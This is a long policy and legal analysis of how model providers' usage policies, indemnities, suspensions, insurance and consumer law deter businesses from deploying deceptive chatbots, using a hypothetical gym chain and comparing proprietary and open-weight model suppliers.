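Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans. The table combines figures from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions of its Transparency Hub. The figures for 2026 come from the company's July update, as reported by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026).

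| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but the totals combine individuals with businesses and include every kind of violation, even opening an account from a country that Anthropic does not serve. The increase therefore doesn't show how much better Anthropic has become at catching deceptive operators. Nobody outside the company can tell, even roughly, how many of the bans were for deceptive chatbots.

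One person or company can also hold many accounts. Moonshot's forwarding scheme alone used more than 5,000, and a man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news used 29. If Anthropic bans a network of 5,000 accounts, then another 5,000 that the same owner opens the next week, the count of banned accounts rises by 10,000 for a single offender. Banning the gym chain, which has one account in its own name, would add one to the count.

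The appeals figures don't establish how many bans were mistaken. 新智元 takes the low success rate as a sign that appealing is nearly pointless and that Anthropic would rather ban many innocent users than miss a guilty one, but it could also mean that most bans were justified. Only about 3% of the accounts banned in early 2026 led to an appeal, and someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. The rise in the appeal success rate from 3% to 11% is more worrying because it suggests that the surge in bans caught more legitimate users, although more lenient reviewers would have had the same effect.

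All these reports lack the most important figure, which is how many deceptive deployments existed in total. No one knows it, so we can't judge how well enforcement works by calculating the share that a provider stopped. A hundred suspensions would be an excellent result if there were 120 dishonest operators and a poor one if there were 10,000. A rise in bans could come from better detection, more misconduct, or both.

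A provider can estimate the total number of some violations by sampling conversations. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 0.002%, or roughly five, contained requests that broke the company's election rules. Those conversations came from Anthropic's own consumer app, and a request to write fake election news can be recognised from the text. Sampling would work less well for the gym, because its chatbot's answers about writing a letter would look polite and ordinary. A provider could get a better estimate by picking operators at random, using their chatbots as a customer would and checking the answers against the companies' published terms. This would be slow, but the sample could be small.

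The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has made Anthropic disclose somewhat more, though not about operators. The company reports on its detection systems and on complaints from users. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only services within the scope of that law, which for Anthropic means certain features of its own Claude app and not, for example, a chatbot on a gym's website.

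EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the figure to investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The 5% to 7% covers revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from customers Anthropic had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of a total $33.2 billion. Anthropic warned that stricter enforcement could slow its growth, but did not say when or by how much.

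The figure includes breaches of every kind, and resellers serving forbidden countries may well account for much of it. EconoTimes also points out that the figure is not a forecast that Anthropic will lose all of this business. Some of these customers may keep their access, perhaps after a warning or after changing what they do. It would help to know which breaches, if any, Anthropic tolerates from paying customers.

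## Does the prospect of paying change what operators do?

Even an operator that will probably escape detection may obey the rules if getting caught would cost it enough. In purely financial terms, deception pays when

gain > (chance of suspension × cost of suspension) + (chance of a claim × (legal liability + indemnity owed)).

The gym chain gains $400,000 a year from its false answer about cancelling. Suppose there is a 5% chance that its provider suspends it, which would cost it $200,000 in extra staff, lost sales and hurried repairs. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that members or a public authority bring a successful claim. The gym would then owe $700,000 under the law ($400,000 in refunds and $300,000 in penalties and legal costs) and would have to reimburse the $150,000 its provider spent defending itself. The expected cost is $10,000 for suspension and $85,000 for claims. The total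 of $95,000 is less than a quarter of the gain.

Only $25,000 of that comes from the contract with the provider ($10,000 for suspension and $15,000 for the indemnity). The gym would face the other $70,000 even if it ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

These chances are guesses, since nobody knows how many deceptive operators get caught. The table shows how the expected cost changes with them.

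| Chance of suspension | Chance of a claim | Expected cost from the law | Expected cost from the contract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | $70,000 | $25,000 | $95,000 |
| 50% | 10% | $70,000 | $115,000 | $185,000 |
| 5% | 30% | $210,000 | $55,000 | $265,000 |
| 5% | 50% | $350,000 | $85,000 | $435,000 |

The gym loses money by lying only in the last row, and only because of the contract. The law alone would cost it $350,000, so the chance of a claim would have to exceed 57% before lying became unprofitable. The contract lowers that threshold to 46%.

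The contract matters most to operators for whom deception is barely worthwhile. A smaller chain that faced the same risks but gained only $80,000 would still profit if only the law applied, but would lose money once the contract added its $25,000. At the original probabilities, the contract changes the decision of operators who would gain between $70,000 and $95,000.

The formula understates the effect of a quick suspension. If the provider cut the gym off after three months and the gym then gave up the lie, its gain would be $100,000 instead of $400,000. If the cost of claims stayed the same, a 63% chance of such a suspension would make the lie unprofitable. A suspension at the end of the year wouldn't, even if it were certain, because the gym would already have made the full $400,000. This assumes that the gym doesn't take the same instructions to another supplier.

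The formula probably overstates the indemnity's expected cost, because many claims against the gym would not involve the provider. If only one in five also named the provider, that cost would fall from $15,000 to $3,000.

People also don't always decide by expected cost. An owner whose savings are in the gym may fear a 10% chance of a claim costing $850,000 far more than its expected cost would suggest. A manager who earns a bonus for keeping members may hardly fear it, because the company would pay and the manager may have left by then.

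### Operators that cannot pay

The calculation so far assumes that the gym has $850,000. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a company treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to its assets, because it has nothing further to lose. In his example, someone with $30,000 reacts to a possible liability of $100,000 as they would to one of $30,000.

Suppose the gym's assets, including whatever it has kept of its gains, total $250,000. A 10% chance of a claim now has an expected cost of $25,000 instead of $85,000. The indemnity adds nothing to this figure, because the gym would already owe more under the law than it has. OpenAI and Anthropic exempt indemnities from the liability cap, but the exemption therefore has no effect on an operator this poor. Of the provider's terms, only the threat of suspension still adds to the deterrent.

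The indemnity could even leave deceived members worse off. If the gym went bankrupt and the members and public authorities were its only creditors, they would get all of the $250,000. If the provider also claimed its $150,000 and the creditors shared the money in proportion to their claims, the members and authorities would get about $206,000 and the provider $44,000.

Shavell's model is about accidents, which the person causing harm can make less likely by taking care. It fits the honest gym, whose chatbot gives wrong answers despite its instructions, better than the dishonest one. Strict liability makes a company pay for any harm it causes, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it was careless. Shavell showed that a negligence rule gives a company with few assets a stronger reason to take care than strict liability does, because taking enough care frees it from liability.

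Suppose testing the honest gym's chatbot costs $20,000 a year and lowers the chance of an $850,000 claim from 10% to 4%. A gym that could pay the full claim would test, because testing cuts its expected loss by $51,000. Under strict liability, a gym with $250,000 in assets would not, because it can lose only what it has, and testing cuts its expected loss by just $15,000. Under a negligence rule, the same gym would test if a court would accept the testing as reasonable care, because testing would then remove its liability and cut its expected loss by $25,000. OpenAI's indemnity works like strict liability, because following the rules does not free the operator from it, so it is a poorly designed incentive for operators with little money to be careful.

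One remedy Shavell considers is extending liability to a related party that has assets of its own and can control what the injurer does. A model provider fits this description fairly well. If the law made it pay for deception by an insolvent operator, the operator's indemnity would be worthless and the provider would bear the loss. The provider would therefore have a reason to check such operators before selling to them, or to ask for proof of insurance.

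However, requiring money or insurance in advance can keep people with few assets out of an activity they should take part in, as Shavell warned in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). A provider that sold only to companies with $1 million in the bank would exclude a two-person start-up with less, even if its chatbot deceived no one.

Some deceptive operators cannot realistically be made to pay. The studio behind the dating apps on Claude operated from China through throwaway organisations. An indemnity from one of these would have been worth almost nothing to Anthropic, and a judgment from an American court might have been worth little more to the users.

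### What insurers will cover

Insurance could pay victims when an operator can't, but US insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose forms much of the industry uses, made new standard exclusions available in January 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which includes any model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses" and so would cover every chatbot discussed here.

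The insurer Berkley has gone further with what it calls an absolute exclusion in policies for directors and officers, fiduciaries, and professional errors and omissions. According to Insurance Journal, it excludes any use of AI, including communications created with AI and a policyholder's failure to spot AI content that came from someone else.

In July 2026 nobody could yet say how many insurers had adopted such clauses. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to adopt them quickly in most kinds of policy, though she thought some would prefer to charge extra and keep the risk. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reports that the start-up insurer Armilla already sells AI cover with Lloyd's of London. The law firm Jones Day says in *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI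 Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) that cyber or property policies may still pay for some losses, such as those from a failed logistics system.

The ISO clauses would hardly affect a claim by the gym's members, because they lost money and a general liability policy mainly covers injuries and damaged property. An errors and omissions policy is more likely to cover wrong answers given to customers, so Berkley's exclusion would matter more. That exclusion would mostly hurt the honest gym, because insurers do not usually pay for deliberate deception even without it.

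Losing insurance might make a solvent operator more careful. Shavell found that insurance gives customers less reason to be careful when the insurer can't see how careful they are, and few insurers can judge a system prompt. An insurer that asked for records of test conversations could reverse this effect by charging careful operators less.

Poor operators may not buy insurance even if it is available. If the gym with $250,000 in assets wanted full cover against a 10% chance of losing $850,000, a fair premium would be $85,000. About 70% of that would pay for losses that the gym would otherwise leave to its creditors, so under Shavell's model it might sensibly choose not to insure.

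Insurance Journal also cites a study by the broker Gallagher, which found that AI-related lawsuits increased by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in the last of those years. The largest groups that the article lists are claims over patents, copyright, and privacy and personal data, so the increase doesn't mean that an operator's own risk of being sued for deception has risen sharply.

### What operators owe under the law

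The best-known ruling on a business chatbot's false statement concerned an honest mistake and a small sum. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in his family. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. According to a page linked in the same answer, they could not apply after travelling. Air Canada refused him a refund, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

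Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". The airline had to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate, whichever part of the site they appeared on. Air Canada had not told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the tribunal decided the case without knowing.

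The decision also weakens the defence that customers should have checked. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was right and another wrong. That reasoning would help a gym member if the gym argued that a notice had told her to verify the chatbot's answers.

A small-claims decision from one Canadian province doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and cases this small do little to deter operators. If 50 of the gym's 5,000 members each recovered $80 plus $125 in fees, the gym would pay $10,250 and keep almost all of its gain. It would take a claim on behalf of many members to deter the gym.

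In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring a case over deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) describes the test as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The gym's false answer easily meets it. Because the test includes omissions, it may also apply to the shopping assistant that ranks products by secret commission, a practice that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's usage policy clearly covers.

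Section 5 alone gives the FTC limited power to collect money for a first offence. But another federal statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, requires companies that sell subscriptions online to provide a simple way to stop the charges, and it allows civil penalties. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. The same statute would cover the gym if its members had joined online.

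Most cases are far smaller than Amazon's. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for deceiving customers about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". That is the same order of magnitude as the $700,000 assumed for the gym. State authorities can also act, and many state consumer laws let customers sue and recover their legal fees.

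California has two statutes specifically about chatbots, and the gym may violate neither. The first, in force since July 2019, makes it unlawful to mislead someone about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or a vote. An operator that clearly discloses the bot is not liable under it. The second has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. As enacted, it requires a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human, and it exempts bots used only for customer service. A gym whose chatbot is labelled as AI but gives false information about cancelling breaks ordinary consumer law instead.

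The companion law, however, could be expensive for the dating apps. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and recover their lawyers' fees. If 2,000 of the apps' 25,000 users lived in California and each proved one violation, the studio would owe at least $2 million. The $1,000 minimum, which the gym's members lack, makes a lawsuit worthwhile for people who have lost only a few dollars each.

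State laws of this kind face some federal pressure. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which companies that secretly steer their AI systems' answers towards ideological ends may be deceiving consumers. In the proposal, the FTC also argues that federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and it singles out Colorado's AI Act. It took comments until 31 July. A rule that a chatbot must identify itself seems much less vulnerable to that argument than a rule that changes the chatbot's answers. Courts, not the FTC, ultimately decide whether a state law survives.

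Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Unlike Anthropic's similarly worded ban on deceptive products, Article 5 applies only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An extra $80 in gym fees probably isn't significant harm to any one member, but the gym would still break the EU's older rules against misleading commercial practices.

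Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date this duty takes effect, and the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act did not change the duty. It falls on the system's "provider", which can include a company that has a chatbot built and launches it under its own name. A gym in Lyon could therefore be the provider of its chatbot, while Anthropic or OpenAI is the provider of the model inside it.

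The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for breaking Article 5, and €15 million or 3% for breaking Article 50. Large companies face the higher of the two amounts and small ones the lower. For a small chain with a turnover of €10 million, the limits would be €700,000 and €300,000. The €300,000 limit, which applies even if the only violation is a missing label, is several times what our gym pays for its model in a year.

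### When the provider is liable too

If the law also held providers responsible for deceptive operators, they would have more reason to enforce their usage policies. American authorities have recently moved away from holding providers responsible. In December 2024 the FTC prohibited Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, from offering any service for generating customer reviews. *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (Bloomberg Law, 22 December 2025) reported that the agency withdrew the order a year later.

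The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains when a company is liable for giving others the means to deceive. Courts and the FTC have accepted such claims against suppliers of deceptive marketing material, sellers of inherently deceptive products, and suppliers that know, or have reason to know, that a customer will use their product to deceive. Rytr's records showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the original complaint did not allege that anyone had published them or that Rytr knew of any deception. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had argued in his earlier dissent that the theory against Rytr would apply equally to makers of pencils and typewriters.

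A general-purpose model has plenty of honest uses, so a provider's liability under this approach depends on what it knows or has reason to know. The gym's provider would face little risk while the lie went unnoticed. If it then received 200 complaints from members and kept serving the gym, it would have reason to know. Providers therefore have an incentive to act on complaints, but also a reason not to monitor operators closely, since monitoring would reveal more deception that they would have to answer for. The "reason to know" standard at least makes it risky to ignore signs of deception deliberately.

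The withdrawal does not protect operators. The FTC states in the same order that it will continue to hold people accountable when they use AI to break the law.

Private lawsuits have reached further up the supply chain. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself in 2024. She alleged, among other things, that many of the app's characters insisted they were real people when users asked. She also sued Google, which had employed the company's founders and supplied it with computing power. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss her claims against Google, though at that stage it had to assume the facts she alleged were true.

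The court accepted two theories under which Google could be liable. The first treats Google as the maker of a component, which is liable if the component was defective, or if it took a substantial part in building the component into a product and this made the product defective. The second is aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help. Negligently failing to know isn't enough, and neither is providing routine business services. Garcia's aiding and abetting claim survived because she alleged that Google's own researchers had identified the dangers of the underlying technology and that Google had adapted its services to Character's particular needs.

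This reasoning would rarely apply to the gym's provider, which sold the gym standard access that anyone can buy and knew nothing of the lie. A provider would be in a weaker position if its engineers had spent months adapting a model for a companion app after colleagues warned them about it. The component theory would also do little for people who only paid too much for a gym, because it belongs to product liability, which mainly covers injuries and damaged property.

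No trial tested these theories. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle, with 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the two companies had also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, on undisclosed terms. Google's willingness to settle suggests that an upstream supplier can end up paying something, but the ruling remains one trial court's decision on unproven allegations.

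Garcia's complaint also raised the problem of companies that can't pay. In August 2024 Google licensed Character's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders, which she alleged left "a shell of a company". She also sued the two founders personally, as did Kentucky's attorney general in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc*, which names the founders but not Google. Personal liability is one way around Shavell's problem, since it lets plaintiffs pursue money that has already left the company.

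Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the Kentucky case, filed on 8 January, as the first by a state over harm from a chatbot. The case is partly about deception. According to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, the state alleges that the company failed to disclose that its chatbots could assure children they were real. The state is seeking civil penalties and the company's profits from the conduct. For an operator doing the calculation above, losing the profits would cancel the gain, and the penalties would be a further loss.

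In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A subpoena is only a demand for information, so it does not mean the FTC considers either company liable for what operators do.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and it can make the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A model provider could therefore owe compensation for harm caused by a chatbot that an operator built. Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person, but the two may agree on how to split the cost.

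Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial loss. A user who developed diagnosed depression because of a companion app might have a claim, but a gym member who paid an extra $80 would not. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in other claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

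### Lawyers, procurement and the missing cases

The threat of an indemnity would be more credible if operators could point to a company that had paid one, but the cases above don't include a known example. Moffatt's dispute involved only a passenger and an airline, and the Character.AI settlements are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how the companies divided the cost.

A provider could also collect on an indemnity without the public learning of it. Disputes under Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement go to arbitration, so a court would normally be involved only if the operator refused to pay the award. Many operators would probably pay before arbitration. The absence of a well-known case is therefore weak evidence that providers never use their indemnities, but claims that stay private can't deter other operators.

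Defenders of indemnities can reply that these clauses change what operators do long before anyone sues. When a bank buys access to a model, its lawyers read the contract and look for terms such as an uncapped promise to pay someone else's legal costs. If they find one, they may ask what the chatbot will tell customers, insist on tests, or require a second person to approve changes to the system prompt. These lawyers think about the whole $850,000, not 10% of it, so the expected cost of $15,000 would understate the indemnity's effect.

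This is plausible for a bank, and it fits Klyman's view that usage policies influence companies that are wary of legal risk. But the bank's lawyers would ask about consumer law even without the indemnity, since consumer law accounts for $700,000 of the $850,000 in our example. The indemnity gives them one more reason to ask. The indemnity probably matters more for uses that no statute clearly forbids, where the usage policy may be the only written rule against what the marketing department wants to do.

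The reply is weaker for smaller operators. A gym chain can accept Anthropic's terms by clicking, and quite possibly nobody with legal training reads them. Even in companies where lawyers do read the terms, they review them when the company signs the contract. If a manager adds a sentence about cancelling to the system prompt eight months later, there is no new contract to review.

Anthropic can prompt a second look, because its commercial terms oblige operators to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about how they use the service. It could ask the gym how members cancel and which part of the membership agreement covers this. Someone at the gym would have to answer in writing and might well consult a lawyer first. If the answer were false, the gym would find it hard to blame the model later.

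If indemnities limit deception mainly through operators' lawyers, operators that negotiate their contracts should deceive end users less often than similar operators that sign up online. A comparison would have to control for wealth and reputation, because companies with legal departments tend to have more of both to lose. Managers who have decided to mislead end users are also unlikely to show the system prompt to the company's lawyers.

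## What an operator gains and loses by changing supplier

An operator that dislikes its provider's terms can switch its chatbot to another model. The gym chain could run an open-weight model on its own machines, rent one from a hosting company, or buy access from a developer reputed to be more relaxed. In each case, its duties to its members under consumer law would stay the same, but its contract and the model's price and quality would change.

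### Open models with rules of conduct

Some developers attach rules to models that anyone can download. Meta's policy for Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, forbade using the model to intentionally deceive or mislead others, for example by presenting its output as human-generated. In 2022, BigScience, the research collaboration behind the BLOOM model, published a responsible-AI licence of the kind that Contractor and colleagues had proposed. The licence forbade generating text in any context, including chatbots, without a clear notice that a machine had written it. A gym that labelled its chatbot as AI would comply with BigScience's rule on notices, but the chatbot's false answer about cancelling would still break Meta's ban.

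Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), which cover the older models in its open-weight Gemma family, show how a developer can try to enforce such rules after a model has been downloaded. A company that passes the model on must include Google's use restrictions as an enforceable provision in its own agreement. Google may end the licence for any breach, and the user must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise".

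Google probably couldn't do anything remotely to a copy on the gym's own server, since the weights are files that work without any connection to Google. It would have to hear about the lie, sue the gym and persuade a court to order the deletion. Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright covers model weights, which would weaken a copyright claim. Google could still sue for breach of contract, but it would struggle to show that a false answer about gym memberships had cost it anything. The terms are easier to enforce against a hosting company, which is publicly known and probably wants to keep a good relationship with Google.

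### Open models with rules about revenue

Several of the leading open-weight models of 2026 come with no rule against deception. Google dropped its own restrictions when it released Gemma 4 in April under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not limit what people use the software for. Google promises developers in *Gemma 4* (2026) that they can build without navigating "prescriptive terms of service". Alibaba chose the same licence for Qwen3.8-27B, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.

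Developers have set stricter commercial terms for their largest models. The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets anyone use, modify and sell the model, but a company that sells access to it must first make a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. The gym would not need one, because the licence exempts products that embed the model in a specific feature. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". A very large dating app built on the model would therefore have to name it on screen, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires of operators.

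Alibaba's licence for the larger Qwen3.8-Max has a similar threshold of $50 million, which applies to companies that sell access to the model or offer an AI work assistant. Companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue may not use Devstral 2, Mistral's coding model from December 2025, as Willison (2026) points out in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) describes the custom licence for the model Amazon released on 1 December as generous but not open source. IntuitionLabs (2026) compared the open-weight families of eight vendors and found no two licensed identically. A bank's lawyers would therefore have to review the licence of each model the bank considered, but a gym could avoid these questions by downloading Gemma 4.

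The Kimi K3 licence requires users to comply with applicable law, so the gym would break the licence by lying to members about their rights. Moonshot would be no more able than Google to notice, and it has not promised to check. The condition also does not cover lawful deception, such as letting people assume a chatbot is human in a country with no disclosure rule.

Moonshot released the weights of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 4 November 2026. Although the new model is built on K3, an operator should still read its licence, because Moonshot has changed its terms between releases before. According to Willison's comparison, K2's licence had the rule about displaying the model's name but did not restrict selling access.

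### The same model on somebody else's servers

K3.1 Pro takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed, which is too large for ordinary consumer hardware (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Most operators would therefore rent access to it from a host, and their contract with the host can include rules that the model's licence lacks.

The terms that apply to Gemma 4 depend on how an operator accesses it. On Google's developer forum, in Dawid_M's thread *GEMMA API. Important question*, a hobbyist asked which rules applied to a tool he was building with the model. Google answered that because he reached Gemma through Google's servers, he had to follow its terms for those services and its Prohibited Use Policy. If he had downloaded the weights, only the Apache licence would have applied. A gym that chose Gemma for its permissive licence but ran it through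 Google would therefore again be bound by a policy that restricts deception.

Other hosts add conditions that have little to do with end users. Databricks forbids customers from using its Kimi models to build competing AI systems and from removing Moonshot's notices. Amazon's general cloud policy bans illegal and fraudulent activity whichever model the customer runs. The gym's lie probably falls under that ban, but the policy covers every kind of computing, so Amazon has no particular reason to examine chatbots.

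Operators can choose among companies that host the same model. Willison found seven companies offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released it. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* similarly says that few teams can run Alibaba's model themselves, but any hosting company can, including those that keep no customer data. This benefits privacy, as the article says, but it also allows a deceptive operator to choose a host that has no conversations to review. If one host suspends the operator, another can supply an identical model.

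An operator that rents a model directly from its developer may still end up using its old supplier's model. Moonshot secretly forwarded requests to Claude for a time, so a gym that had left Anthropic for Kimi during that period might still have had its members' questions about cancelling answered by Claude.

### xAI's contract is not lenient on paper

xAI has a reputation for permissive models, but the April 2025 version of xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* is in some respects tougher on operators than Anthropic's terms. The operator must follow a separate acceptable use policy and the law. It must also not "represent that Output was human-generated", so the dating apps that ran on Claude would have breached this contract too.

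xAI may suspend an operator immediately if its use of the service raises suspicion of fraud, misuse or illegal activity. The operator must indemnify xAI for any claim from an end user, with no exclusion for cases where xAI is at fault. The liability cap does not apply to the operator's obligations under the section that contains the use restrictions. If the gym's deception caused xAI a direct loss, xAI could therefore recover more than a year's fees even if no outsider sued. Anthropic would be limited to the cap.

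The gym would get less in return. xAI promises to cover IP claims, except to the extent that the infringement arises from combining its service with other products, which expressly include the operator's own chatbot. It also lists output among the indemnity's exclusions, although that sentence is badly drafted and might mean only material the customer supplied.

A vendor with strict terms is still permissive if it never enforces them. xAI deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days unless it has flagged them as possible violations or has another reason to keep them, so it evidently does some monitoring. An operator can't tell from the contract how much monitoring xAI does, or whether it looks for deceptive businesses.

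Mistral and DeepSeek have both released models under permissive licences, but this does not mean that their hosted services allow deception. As with Gemma, an operator that uses the developer's own servers also accepts a service contract. Even a policy with no rule on deception would cover the gym if it had the usual ban on unlawful use.

### How much worse the open models are

Operators that move to an open-weight model usually give up some quality. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days, using an index that puts models from different years on one scale. For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Another Claude model had reached 337 about 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo,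 the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates are close. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro trails the top proprietary models by 11 to 12 points on a third index.

Scores on these indexes depend mostly on difficult tasks, and explaining how to cancel a gym membership isn't difficult. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the lag matters for tasks that would take a person more than about eight hours, and that either kind of model can do shorter ones. The gym could probably manage with Gemma 4, whose largest version has about a ninetieth of K3.1 Pro's parameters. An operator whose companion app has to keep a character consistent over months of conversation might lose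 more by switching to a weaker model.

Prices vary a good deal between suppliers. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens on Moonshot's service. (Tokens are the short pieces of text by which suppliers charge.) That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. If the gym ran such a model itself and had to rent suitable machines for $25 an hour, keeping them on all year would cost $219,000, compared with its present bill of $60,000. Gupta reports in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* that businesses accept higher costs and a weaker model with Ergo to keep their data to themselves, a motive unrelated to deception.

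The table compares the main routes for an operator like the gym.

| | Anthropic or OpenAI | xAI (April 2025 terms) | Open model on a rented host | Llama 3.1 or older Gemma on own machines | Gemma 4 or Kimi K3 on own machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on deception | Yes | No passing off output as human; further rules in a separate policy | Depends on host and licence | Yes | None, but Kimi K3 requires lawful use |
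| Monitoring | Yes, with large gaps | Some | Some to none | None | None |
| Risk of cut-off | Suspension | Immediate suspension on suspicion | Suspension, but other hosts offer the same model | Low, since the developer would have to sue | Very low |
| IP cover | Yes, with exclusions | Narrow | Depends on host | None | None |
| Duty to indemnify | Yes, uncapped | Yes, uncapped, for any end-user claim | Depends on host | Llama yes, Gemma no | None |
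| Hosting cost | Included in the price | Included in the price | K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 | Operator pays for machines | Modest for Gemma 4, high for Kimi K3 |
| Quality gap | None for the best models | Outside Raschka's comparison of open models | 93 days for K3.1 Pro | Larger, because the models are older | 95 days for Kimi K3 at release; larger for Gemma 4 |

A dishonest gym that leaves Anthropic loses less protection against intellectual property claims than an honest one would, because Anthropic could already refuse to defend it on the grounds that its use broke the terms. For an honest gym with a 2% chance each year of a $200,000 copyright claim, the lost protection would be worth about $4,000 a year.

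American operators that use Chinese open-weight models also risk US government restrictions on them. The newsletter Interconnected notes that the government has debated ways to block or discourage their use. According to Mozilla, the government considered a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. A ban could stop American hosts from offering the models, though it could not erase weights that the gym had already downloaded.

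### What leaving is worth to the gym

Suppose the gym switches to a downloaded copy of Gemma 4, whose licence imposes no indemnity and whose developer cannot suspend the gym's access. On the earlier assumptions, the gym makes $400,000 a year by lying through its present provider's model. Expected costs of $70,000 under the law and $25,000 under the contract reduce that to $305,000. With Gemma, the gym would avoid the contract cost and keep $330,000. Switching is therefore worth $25,000 a year, before the cost of the move.

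That would cover only a cheap move. The technical part can be very simple. Willison tried K3.1 Pro with a tool that works with any service compatible with OpenAI's interface, and supplied little more than a new address, a key and the model's name. The gym would also have to test the chatbot on its members' questions and rewrite any instructions that didn't work as intended with the new model. If all this cost $15,000, the gym would recover the money within a year, but if it cost $40,000, that would take until the second year.

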